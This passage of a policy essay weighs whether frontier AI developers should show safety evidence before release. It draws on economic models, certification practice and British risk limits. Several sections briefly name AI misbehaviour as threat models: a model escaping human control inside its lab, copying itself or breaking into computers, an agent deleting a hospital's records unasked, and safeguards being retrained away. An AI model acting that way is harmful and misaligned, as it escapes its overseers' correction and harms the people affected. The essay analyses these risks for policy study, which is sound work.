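However, certification does not normally require a supplier to foresee every use. Red Hat got its Linux for cars certified based on assumed uses, which carmakers must check. Motors also have safety standards for hazards such as overheating and electric shock, which exist whatever someone attaches to the motor.

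A large AI company also knows much more about its customers than a motor factory does, because many frontier models run only as online services and the developer can see what people ask of them. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, count this as a notable potential advantage because it lets a company identify malicious users afterwards. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, adds that a malfunction becomes foreseeable to developers once they know about it, even if ordinary users would never spot it. He thinks whoever develops or deploys the system should then be responsible for preventing harm from it.

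The comparison with motors is weakest for AI agents because, unlike motors, they choose their own steps towards a goal they are given and carry them out with tools such as a web browser or an email account. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) described models as mathematical functions that only calculate numbers until someone connects them to something. This still fairly describes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, but the leading developers now make those connections themselves and sell the connected systems.

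In Ng's terms, such an agent is an application. He also thinks obligations should grow with reach, so a company whose chatbot has 100 million users should be more transparent than a project with 100 test users. The argument from unforeseeable uses is therefore a much stronger defense of a bare model than of the products the biggest AI companies sell.

### 2. Safety belongs to a system in its setting, so nobody can certify a bare model

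Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, in which a criminal uses an email to trick someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may be an ordinary message about a deadline, while the harm is in the attachment or web page, which the model never sees. A model could avoid ever writing a phishing email only by refusing to write any emails. Similarly, most of a bioterrorist's questions would be about ordinary biology, so a model could avoid ever helping one only by refusing all bioengineering requests. They conclude that, with a few exceptions, nobody can ask whether a model is safe without specifying a context.

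Bloomfield and Rushby make a similar argument from engineering. The first five of aviation's eight steps, from describing the environment to validating the safety requirements, are difficult for a model intended as a component in many products, because nobody yet knows the product or its surroundings. The companies that build the products have to do this work instead.

Hazard analysis is difficult for a general-purpose model because the severity of an error depends on how the model is used. A bad film recommendation does little harm, but a wrong answer about a drug dose may kill a patient. Unless engineers can grade the severity, they cannot tell which level of the aircraft standard applies.

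A product can also perform well in its maker's tests and badly in use. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, describes a tool from the medical software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which improved its test results but didn't help it detect cases that nobody had noticed. A model with thousands of uses has many more chances to fail in this way than Epic's tool, which had only one use.

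The premise that only a complete system in its setting can be safe can also lead to a much stricter conclusion, that a developer has no grounds for calling its general-purpose model safe. Dobbe, who works on system safety at Delft University of Technology, calls "Safe General-Purpose AI" an oxymoron. He suggests that for many safety-critical settings, it may be more logical to avoid general-purpose AI and build simpler models or other solutions that engineers can analyse.

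Dobbe argues that AI researchers often mistake reliability for safety. A face recognition system may work perfectly and still harm people if a government uses it to persecute them, while an unreliable weather model may be safe in aviation because pilots receive fresh measurements and are trained for sudden changes. He also warns of the "curse of flexibility". Software has no physical limits, so developers can keep adding functions until nobody understands what the program should and should not do.

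Aviation already works on this principle. If engineers cannot establish that a component is safe enough for its function, they leave it out or surround it with something they can assess. The fact that a bare model cannot be certified is therefore no reason to allow it into a flight computer. Ng would probably agree, since he wants strict rules for dangerous applications. The remaining dispute is whether anyone should also examine the model itself before release.

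Bloomfield and Rushby think assessors could do some of this work by choosing uses to study. One approach is to take the worst cases, as nuclear engineers do when they design a reactor to withstand the largest credible tsunami. The safety commitments that AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024 appear to take this approach, though the two complain that nobody explained how the cases were chosen. Bloomfield and Rushby would add representative uses and take each through all eight steps. Everyday uses matter because a minor risk can become intolerable when a model repeats it at vast scale. Assessors might still struggle to find cases that cover enough of what people do with a model.

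Some hazards also vary little from one use to another. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) call safety in a particular context of use "downstream". Work on frontier AI is typically about "upstream" safety, such as whether a model can evade human control or explain how to make a bomb. In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, Cullen (2024) argues that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the system or setting around it, and that blanket rules against either are unhelpful.

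Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this. Their 2024 essay is mainly about misuse, and they think its argument applies less strongly to accidents and other failures. They make exceptions even for misuse, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however people use them.

Upstream hazards have a setting too. A model that tried to escape human control might do so inside the company that trained it, before any customer had used it. But the developer knows that setting well. It can describe its own network, the staff who work with the model and the permissions the model has, and the first of the eight steps begins with that description. The developer can therefore do the analysis without knowing what products customers will build.

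### 3. Demanding the impossible amounts to a ban and concentrates power

Howard argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose device, whether a computer or a pen, will never cause harm. If a regulator demands that guarantee, a developer can comply only by keeping the full model private and offering the public a narrow, controlled service. People inside the company still have the full model and can use it to build better ones. If AI becomes as powerful as the regulator fears, everyone else will want the same access. Some will steal the model, and rich organisations will train their own, which he estimated in 2023 would cost around $100 million. He fears that the technology would end up with the wealthy and the unscrupulous, and that the licensing board itself could become the most powerful group in the world.

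Ng suspects that some large companies encourage fear of AI because licensing would "pull up the ladder" behind them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argues in *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime* that audits and impact assessments take time and money that start-ups lack and their larger rivals have. The firm invests in start-ups, so it has a commercial interest in the question, as the large developers do.

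The guarantee that Howard describes is stricter than anything in aviation. The FAA limits how often an airliner's systems may fail, but it does not require Boeing to guarantee that nobody will crash an airliner on purpose. After the hijackings of September 2001, it required stronger cockpit doors, which make hijacking harder but not impossible. A regulator could likewise ask AI developers for safeguards that make misuse harder, without asking them to guarantee that it never happens.

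Ng says that showing AI cannot cause human extinction is like proving a negative. But he also offers the kind of evidence that an assessor could examine, a rough estimate of the chance that an AI system wipes out humanity in the next hundred years. He puts the chance that a leading system adopts a goal involving human extinction at less than 0.1%, the chance that other leading systems fail to raise the alarm or stop it at less than 1%, and the chance that it gains the means at less than 1%:

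0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0000001, or one in ten million

This multiplication works only if each figure already assumes that the earlier steps have happened. If companies train their systems in similar ways, a flaw that turns one system against people may also be present in the others, making them less likely to raise the alarm. Changing the middle figure from 1% to 50% raises the result fiftyfold, to one in 200,000.

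Ng calls his calculation hypothetical and its assumptions debatable. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust all such figures because there is no record of similar events and no precise model to base them on. If they are right, a developer could not show that it met a numerical limit on catastrophic risk, and Ng's figure of one in ten million should not reassure anyone either.

Failing the highest standard need not amount to a ban. On an airliner, for example, software that falls short of level A may still run the in-flight films. The argument that failing would amount to a ban is much stronger for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Once the weights are public, the developer cannot confine the model to harmless uses, and Ng wrote in 2024 that there was no known defence against people retraining such a model to remove its safeguards. Requiring certification for the model's most dangerous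 possible use could therefore come close to prohibiting open release.

Kapoor and Narayanan have since tried to define when a restriction goes too far. Their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute answers the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks that AI's unpredictable dangers justify extraordinary action by governments. They give three marks of an extraordinary intervention:

- It restricts an activity because of harm that people anticipate, before anyone has demonstrated it.
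- It limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as companies whose tools a criminal might misuse.
- It bypasses the normal processes of government through emergency declarations or executive orders.

An intervention need not have all three, but the more it has, the stronger the justification it needs.

Their historical examples are the internet and encryption. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information online. The version that passed applied only to people who knowingly aided a crime. The US government also restricted exports of encryption software, proposed a way for officials to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released an encryption program. Court rulings and executive action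 later reversed the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

These are good examples of governments overreacting to a general-purpose technology, but Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the record is mixed. Americans accepted more FBI surveillance after terrorists began using dynamite. Early licensing of American nuclear reactors was also precautionary and came through ordinary legislation.

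A certification law for frontier AI would have the first mark because it would act on anticipated harm. Whether it had the second would depend on the harm. A developer is not directly responsible when a fraudster misuses its model, but it is when its own agent deletes a hospital's records without being asked to. The law need not have the third mark, because a legislature could debate and pass it in the usual way.

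The view that governments should regulate uses of AI has had powerful supporters in Washington. Perault's *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (2025), written for Andreessen Horowitz, argued that governments have long regulated technology this way and that no single law governs how computers are built. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act makes that less true in Europe. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on the security of new AI models. NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026) quotes White House adviser David Sacks as saying the order "expressly forbids" any new licensing, preclearance or permitting regime.

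Within two weeks, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls on the AI company Anthropic, which took down its Fable and Mythos models. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described the controls as effectively a licensing regime. The government also paused the launch of an OpenAI model, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). A few weeks later, another adviser, Sriram Krishnan, still promised there would be no "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves medicines. He said requiring "a team of lawyers before you can get a model out" would slow progress.

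The administration thus blocked models despite rejecting licensing in principle. By Kapoor and Narayanan's own criteria, sudden controls on one company are more extraordinary than an approval process set up by law. Lorica (2026), who also prefers to regulate applications through existing laws, asks in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* who would set the criteria for testing models and who would decide that a model was safe enough. Those questions are hard for any certification scheme, but its designers would at least have to answer them before anyone was refused permission.

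### 4. Resilience works better than control at the source

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal", meaning that, like electricity and the internet, it may transform society but people can remain in control of it. They expect its economic effects to take decades, because organisations must first build products and change how they work. Electric power barely showed in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station opened, until factory owners redesigned their buildings and production lines around it.

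They favour dealing with the dangers through resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training can stop a phishing attack whether a person or a model wrote the message. Laboratories that make synthetic DNA can screen their orders, and governments can track access to dangerous materials. These defences also work against attackers who have no AI.

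They oppose the alternative, nonproliferation, which is their word for policies that limit how many people can obtain powerful AI, such as licences and bans on open-weight models. They argue that the necessary knowledge is already widespread and that falling costs would force governments to adopt ever harsher controls. In 2026 they estimated that publicly available models were at most a few months behind the best closed ones. Restrictions could also leave many products dependent on the same few models, so one flaw would affect them all, as when worms spread through Windows computers in the 2000s.

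Kapoor and Narayanan's best evidence comes from computer security. For years, fuzzers, which feed unusual inputs to software until something breaks, have found flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone could download them, including criminals, but defenders gained more because they had fuller access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that teenagers brought down leading shopping sites and search engines in the internet's early years, and they think it plausible that government action could have reduced the damage.

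Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the slow spread of electricity offers little reassurance about deliberate misuse. An attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt a technology. Their argument about misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society has prepared. They name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as poorly defended. A criminal could start using a new model on the day of its release, while a hospital might need years to replace its old computers.

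Much of the resilience they recommend does not yet exist. They call government efforts so far underwhelming and explain that resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, which is not a known strength of the US federal government. This is a good reason to improve government, but anyone deciding whether to release a model this year has to consider the defences now in place.

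Resilience also moves costs from AI companies to everyone else. Kapoor and Narayanan present it as an advantage that resilience imposes no costs on developers. But in 2024 they wrote that defending against misuse costs the rest of society a great deal, and that developers morally ought to bear some of that cost because they profit from AI's beneficial uses. Requiring developers to produce evidence before release would be one way to make them pay a share, although it would not fund defences such as new computers for a hospital.

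A government can pursue both resilience and checks on the model. Founders Pledge's *Building global resilience to AI risks* describes resilience as another layer of defence and a backup in case prevention fails. Kapoor and Narayanan regard voluntary testing before release as a fairly mild intervention that could give defenders time to prepare if done well.

Their optimism about accidents also depends on somebody demanding evidence. In the 2025 essay, they expect that organisations will not trust an AI system with important decisions until it has proved reliable in less important ones, and they credit regulators such as the FDA with enforcing this caution in dangerous fields. The certification that critics call unfair to AI is therefore part of what makes AI "normal" in those fields.

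AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes several of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control AI systems without first aligning them (making them pursue the goals their developers intend). It also objects to how Narayanan and Kapoor set aside "speculative" risks, which they define as risks whose true probability might be zero. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. They put an AI catastrophe caused by misaligned goals in the same category.

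But the astronomers responded to that 2% by making more observations, which settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise want more research on AI risks, more transparency from developers and better reporting of failures, but they are much less willing to restrict anyone while the evidence comes in. Whether it is reasonable to wait depends on how much harm a mistake could do in the meantime and whether anyone could undo it.

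## Do catastrophic and irreversible stakes justify a stricter standard, and how strict?

Engineers made boilers and wiring safer largely by studying accidents. That works only if people survive the accident, find out what caused it, and change the design before it happens again. Some AI researchers think frontier AI could cause accidents that leave nobody able to do this. If they are right, engineers can't rely on accidents for evidence and must get it another way before the system operates.

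Harm is irreversible when nobody can restore the earlier state or correct the error. Every death is irreversible for the person who dies, but the survivors can still correct the error, as Massachusetts could by passing a boiler law after the Grover factory explosion. Human extinction would leave nobody to do so. Other cases lie in between. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot recall the copies, and an AI system that had spread to computers outside its developer's control might be impossible to shut down. In September 2026 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said he saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" very soon (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

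This argument applies to only some of what frontier AI does. It doesn't justify demanding extra evidence about a chatbot that gives bad cooking advice, because the developer can notice the mistake and fix it.

Malo Bourgon heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of extinction from AI. He agreed before Canadian MPs that many people who had warned about earlier technologies were wrong about the effects, but said some were right, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. Nuclear weapons turned out to be real and catastrophic, he said, and governments treat them very differently from the internet.

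His answer shows that a list of false alarms does not settle the question, but it does not show that AI belongs with nuclear weapons. He argued for that separately, on the grounds that a system able to do human thinking could automate automation itself, which no earlier technology could do. The list is also weak because history could never include a technology that ended humanity, however dangerous some technologies were, since nobody would be left to look back on it.

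In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, Russell (2023), a computer scientist at Berkeley, told US senators that developers should have to show regulators that their systems are safe before release, as makers of reactors, aircraft and medicines do. He conceded that "safe" is too vague a requirement at present, and proposed starting with proof that a system will not do certain unacceptable things, such as copying itself or breaking into other computers, revealing classified information, or defaming real people. Irreversibility is a strong reason to require this proof for self-copying and break-ins, but a weak reason to require it for defamation, which courts already deal with afterwards.

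Some people in the industry still expect governments to learn from an accident. Russell told NDTV in February 2026 that the chief executive of one AI company had privately described a Chernobyl-scale disaster as the best case, because it would make governments regulate. The remark is second-hand, and Russell did not name the speaker. Such a disaster would be a useful warning only if it came before a larger one and resembled it closely enough for people to learn how to prevent it.

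### Expected loss and disputed probabilities

The simplest argument for a strict standard is based on expected loss, which is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. About 8 billion people are alive, so a 10% chance of extinction amounts to an expected loss of 800 million lives. An Anthropic safety researcher put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. Ng's hypothetical figure of one in ten million over a century gives an expected loss of 800 lives, fewer than many ordinary industries kill.

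Other estimates are just as far apart. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99.99%. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, calls any figure a wild guess but thinks a catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. They may not be estimating the same thing, because some people mean literal extinction and others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society.

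Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, finds the whole discussion too imprecise. He starts from a standard formula that calculates risk by multiplying a hazard's probability, the value of what is exposed to it, and how vulnerable that is. The exposure here could be enormous, as it could include every human life from some date onwards. But he argues that "AI" is not a well-defined hazard and that less dramatic losses are far more likely. This is a fair criticism of stating the risk as a bare percentage, and also an argument for carrying out a proper hazard analysis.

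The expected loss can be large even when the probability is uncertain. Suppose a regulator thinks Ng is nine times as likely to be right as someone who says 10%. The weighted average of their estimates is still about 1%, or 80 million expected deaths, and nearly all of it comes from the estimate the regulator considers less credible. To dismiss the risk, the regulator would need to be almost certain that the pessimists are wrong. But anyone can raise such an average by announcing a large number, so the regulator should weight each estimate by how well its author can defend the reasoning behind it.

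### The value of waiting

In 1974 two papers, one by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher and the other by Claude Henry, showed that irreversibility changes a decision even for someone who isn't averse to risk. Arrow and Fisher considered whether to develop a piece of wild land. An owner who waits a year can still build on the land, but can't restore the wilderness after building. Keeping the choice open therefore has a value of its own if people may learn something in the meantime.

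In a hypothetical example, a new technology would bring a benefit of 10 in its first year. After that, it has a 90% chance of bringing a further benefit of 100 and a 10% chance of doing irreversible damage of 500. A year of testing would show which outcome to expect, and nobody would release the technology if the tests predicted the damage.

Release now: 10 + (0.9 × 100) − (0.1 × 500) = 50

Test for a year first: 0.9 × 100 = 90

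Releasing the technology now passes an ordinary cost-benefit test because its value, 50, is more than zero, but waiting is worth 90. The result reverses if people can withdraw the technology when it goes wrong. If withdrawal limits the damage to 20, releasing now is worth 10 + 90 − 2 = 98, which is more than waiting is worth. The result also reverses if nobody learns anything during the year of testing. Waiting then only delays the same gamble and loses the first year's benefit, so it is worth 90 − 50 = 40, less than the 50 from releasing now.

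The case for waiting therefore depends on someone producing information during the delay. Requiring evidence is more likely to achieve this than a pause alone, because the developer must learn something before it can proceed.

Researchers disagree about how much further observation would reduce the uncertainty about catastrophic AI risk. Narayanan and Kapoor compare catastrophic misalignment to the asteroid YR4, where further observation resolved the threat. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that the uncertainty about AI is closer to that about nuclear war, where a 10% estimate reflects how unpredictable events are and more observation would barely change it. If that is right, the danger is harder to dismiss, but waiting a year to learn more would also help less. Which comparison fits probably depends on the part of the problem. Testers can study whether a particular model will help with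 a pathogen, but they can't test in advance how rival governments would behave during a crisis.

In the economist Joshua Gans's model of regulation under uncertainty, by contrast, tools that act after harm, particularly liability, do better than advance restrictions in many scenarios. Liability is attractive when nobody yet knows which uses are dangerous, because companies can experiment freely but must pay for the damage they cause. It works much less well for catastrophic and irreversible harms, because a company cannot pay compensation larger than its assets and extinction would leave nobody to claim it.

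### Precaution without paralysis

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has tried to turn these ideas into a rule for governments, the catastrophic harm precautionary principle. Under it, regulators give special attention to the worst outcomes, even when they cannot put reliable probabilities on them. In the modest form, they only have to count the full expected loss from unlikely disasters, which people tend to ignore. A stronger form adds a safety margin, much as a householder pays more for fire insurance than the average loss from fires. The strongest form is maximin, choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein would reserve it for cases where the probabilities are truly unknown, the worst outcome is terrible, and avoiding it does not mean giving up too much.

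He rejects the broader idea that governments should forbid anything that might cause serious harm, because everything might, including the ban. For example, a country that refuses nuclear power to avoid meltdowns may burn more coal, which kills people through air pollution and warms the climate for centuries.

Restrictions on AI could also do damage that is hard to undo. *Radical Optionality* warns that governments may lock in badly designed rules if they act too early, and may lose the chance to govern the technology if they act too late. Rules might entrench a few large companies, as Howard fears, or let less careful developers take the lead.

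The two kinds of irreversibility differ in degree. Nobody can recall published weights, whereas a legislature can repeal a licensing law, though the companies and officials who benefit from it will resist. That favours demanding evidence over imposing a permanent ban, because a developer can proceed once it has the evidence. If the demand is impossible to meet, however, it has the same effect as a permanent ban.

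### Acemoglu and Lensman's model

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman apply the value of waiting to a general-purpose technology. They imagine an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If a disaster happens, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back, as when schools that depend on chatbots cannot give them up. The more capable the technology is by then, the greater the damage.

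A sector should switch to the technology only when the immediate gain exceeds the expected permanent loss. In the main example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming. If one is coming, it has a 5% chance of arriving each year, and half the sectors using the technology will be unable to stop using it. A sector that switches at the start therefore has a 0.5% chance of permanent damage a year (0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5).

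Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. Under these assumptions, the probability falls from 20% to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and 3% after 40. The least dangerous sectors should switch first and the most dangerous last, with adoption speeding up as confidence grows. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology raises the economy's growth rate from 2% to 2.6%, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%.

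If a disaster would do large damage, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly. One reason is that faster improvement also increases the damage. The other is that so much of the technology's benefit lies in the future that a short delay hardly reduces the total. If the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster growth makes faster adoption optimal.

The 40 and 60 years are not a timetable for AI. Acemoglu and Lensman chose the 20% by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to allow for lesser disasters, and they assumed damage of one to five times a sector's output. They also assumed that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so switching brings no gain at first. That is no longer true of AI for many kinds of work. In their model, people also learn about the danger at the same rate whether or not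 anyone uses the technology. If cautious early use is the best way to learn, some sectors should start sooner.

Their more dependable result is that private companies adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage it causes. One remedy is to let companies use it freely in sectors where the possible harm is small and bar it from the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen. This resembles Ng's preference for regulating applications, and neither would address an accident inside the laboratory that trains the model.

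### Charles Jones on growth and extinction

The Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction would be worth taking for much faster economic growth. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, first supposes that AI raises consumption by 10% for every year people use it, and that each year of use also carries a fixed chance of killing everyone. Continuing is worthwhile as long as

annual risk of extinction × value of a year of life < annual growth

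Jones values a year of life at six times a year's consumption, because US estimates put the value at around $250,000 and annual consumption per person is about $40,000. At a 1% risk, the left side is 6%, which is below 10%, so people should use AI. At a 2% risk, the left side is 12%, so they should shut AI down at once.

As people become richer, life becomes more valuable relative to additional consumption, so at a 1% risk they should stop using AI when the multiple reaches ten. How long this takes depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's welfare. People should then use AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one in three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, welfare has an upper limit, and people should stop after four and a half years, with 57% more consumption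 and a 4% total risk of extinction.

In a second model, the whole risk of extinction comes at once, when people adopt AI. The table shows the largest such risk worth accepting. Without AI, growth is 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. "Unlimited wealth" is an extreme case in which AI immediately makes consumption infinite.

| γ | 10% growth | Unlimited wealth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited wealth and half the death rate |
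|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

Jones considers values of γ above 1 more plausible, since lower values imply that people should accept almost any chance of annihilation in exchange for infinite wealth. With a γ of 2 or 3, even infinite wealth does not justify a 10% risk. If AI also halves the death rate, a risk of more than 25% becomes acceptable, because additional years of life do not lose value the way extra consumption does.

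These percentages are the highest risk that people should accept if the only choice is to take AI as it is or do without it forever. Jones leaves out the option of reducing the risk first, and acknowledges that it may be best to delay until nobody can reduce it further. A 4.9% cutoff therefore does not justify accepting a 4% risk if another year of work would reduce it to 1%.

### Tiny probabilities and vast losses

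Jones also considers people who give future generations nearly the same weight as those alive today. So many lives are then at stake that no risk of extinction is worth taking for wealth alone, and the cutoff falls towards zero. Critics object that, by this reasoning, a one-in-a-trillion chance of a large enough loss would outweigh every present benefit, and a government could ban any technology for which someone had imagined a terrible enough outcome.

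The same reasoning can just as easily support recklessness. When Jones gives the future great weight and also assumes that AI halves the death rate, the cutoff rises above 90%, even with a γ of 3, because the benefit of longer lives for all future generations outweighs the danger. A method whose cutoff moves from about zero to over 90% when one assumption changes is a poor basis for a safety limit.

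The case for demanding evidence does not depend on counting future generations. At a 10% or even a 1% risk, the expected deaths among people now alive are reason enough to act, and people insure their homes against less likely events. Only someone who accepts a figure closer to Ng's would need to count future generations for the loss to look large. The objection is therefore strong against demands to eliminate the last one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe, but it is weak when the demand is to investigate a risk that many specialists put at 1% or more.

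### How many lives would delay cost?

AI may save lives, so delaying it could lead to deaths. In his more optimistic cases, Jones assumes that AI would cut the annual death rate from 1% to 0.5%. On that assumption, each year of delay would lead to the deaths of an additional 0.5% of the population. If we count only people now alive and treat every death alike, a year's delay would be worthwhile only if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.5 percentage points.

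That is easy to imagine if the risk of extinction is 10%, since a year's delay would have to remove only a twentieth of it. If the risk is already 0.25%, removing all of it would not justify even one year's delay. The break-even point is lower if extinction would take more years from each person than AI would give each person it saves. If extinction would take 40 years on average and AI would give ten, the break-even point falls from 0.5 to 0.125 percentage points per year of delay, so removing a 0.25% risk would justify a delay of up to two years. Counting future generations would justify a longer delay.

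The estimate is very generous to AI, because it assumes that a medicine reaches everybody on the day it is discovered. It also assumes that the whole technology has to wait, but a developer could withhold a model's most dangerous abilities while hospitals continued to use the rest. The harm from delay is therefore a reason to apply a strict standard narrowly, and not to rely on waiting alone to keep reducing the risk.

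*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the danger from AI is justified in most of the scenarios it considers, even if future generations count for nothing. The paper compares AI with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of its GDP to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. US policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. The result depends on the money being effective, but 1% of GDP is about $300 billion a year for the United States, so the expense of assurance is a weak objection for anyone who accepts that AI poses a risk of that size.

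### The risks British regulators tolerate

None of this yet sets a limit on acceptable risk. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that almost nobody would accept a one-in-ten risk of catastrophe from a plane, a drug or a reactor, and gives the hypothetical example of Boeing's head of safety announcing such odds before takeoff. Passengers could get off that plane, but people cannot opt out of a catastrophe caused by someone else's AI system, and regulators usually set tighter limits for risks that others impose.

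Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) has published unusually explicit limits. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* divides risks into three regions. An unacceptable risk is one that HSE would rule out whatever the benefits, barring exceptional reasons. A broadly acceptable risk is so small that regulators would not usually ask for more. Between them lies tolerable risk, which people accept in return for a benefit provided that someone has assessed it properly, keeps it as low as reasonably practicable, and reviews it periodically. HSE gives these guidelines for the risk of death:

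| Who or what is at risk | Unacceptable above | Broadly acceptable below |
|---|---|---|
| A worker | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in a million a year |
| A member of the public on whom others impose the risk | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in a million a year |
| 50 or more people in one accident at a major industrial site | 1 in 5,000 a year | No figure given |

HSE says the upper limits on risk "rarely bite", because most industries do much better and because public concern often determines whether a risk is acceptable before the limits matter. From 1994 to 1999, the public's annual risk of death from gas was about 1 in 1.5 million, but HSE acted against landlords who skipped safety checks. After four young people died in a canoeing accident at Lyme Bay in 1993, Britain introduced licences for commercial adventure activities, although deaths had been rare.

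The figure for 50 deaths comes from a study of the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, whose risk ministers judged only just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that the figure may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. A related document on nuclear risk, hosted by Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, says that other industries need not have precisely the same limits, but that all of them need to be clear about what their risks are.

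Two parts of HSE's guidance matter more for AI than its numbers. When uncertainty is great, HSE may focus on how bad the consequences would be instead of how likely they are. It also holds that society regards some consequences as too extreme to accept, however improbable. But HSE counts benefits too. Electricity carries an individual risk of death of about one in a million a year, and HSE notes that it saves many more lives than it takes because it provides light, heat and life-support machines.

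### Converting an AI risk into an annual limit

One proposal in the debate about AI safety cases is to limit the existential risk that a company creates over its whole lifetime to 0.25%. Spread evenly over ten years, that is

0.25% ÷ 10 = 0.025% a year, or 1 in 4,000

A risk of 1 in 4,000 a year is 2.5 times the UK Health and Safety Executive's limit of 1 in 10,000 for an imposed risk, and 250 times the 1 in a million it considers broadly acceptable. A 10% risk over ten years is roughly 1 in 100 a year, which is 100 times the limit and 10,000 times the broadly acceptable level.

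The calculation gives only a sense of scale, because the risk may not be spread evenly over the years and the figure covers only one company. If all of the risk fell in the year when a company first used a much more capable model, that year's risk would be 1 in 400, or 25 times the limit. Five companies that each used up the same allowance would together create a risk of about 1 in 80.

HSE's limit for individuals is the same whether people die separately or together. If each of 8 billion people faced an independent 1 in 4,000 annual risk of death, about 2 million would die every year, and the survivors could investigate. A 1 in 4,000 annual risk of extinction would kill nobody in most years, but extinction would leave nobody to investigate. Jones models the two risks as equivalent because each person's chance of dying is the same, but he acknowledges that many people would be more cautious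 about extinction. Some existential catastrophes, such as a permanent loss of human control, might also leave many people alive, and a limit on deaths would not cover them.

HSE's figure for gas comes from counting deaths, while any figure for human extinction from AI is a judgment about something that has never happened.

### Thresholds for frontier AI

At the Seoul summit in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) examines how other industries set such thresholds. A risk threshold limits how likely a given amount of harm may be, whereas a capability threshold limits what a model may be able to do before its developer must add safeguards. Risk thresholds are better in principle because they concern the harm itself, but capability thresholds are easier to use because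 testers can measure what a model does.

Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds. A company would decide what chance of, say, a successful biological attack it could accept, work out which abilities would raise the risk above that level, and then test for those abilities. The risk threshold should inform that choice but not determine it, because estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable. They think governments have the most legitimacy to set these limits, and that companies should experiment in the meantime.

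They do not propose a number, perhaps because existing limits in other fields offer little guidance. In a survey they cite, the acceptable frequency of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year across industries and countries, a 100,000-fold difference. Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from elsewhere. Few have systematically weighed costs against benefits, although the shipping industry has tried.

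Whoever sets a threshold must also specify which harms it covers. The US government once set a limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch: debris, toxic gas and blast. It later replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. The overall standard barely changed, but comparing one of the old limits with the new one would make it look three times looser. An AI company could likewise meet a strict-looking limit on each of twenty dangers while the total risk remained high.

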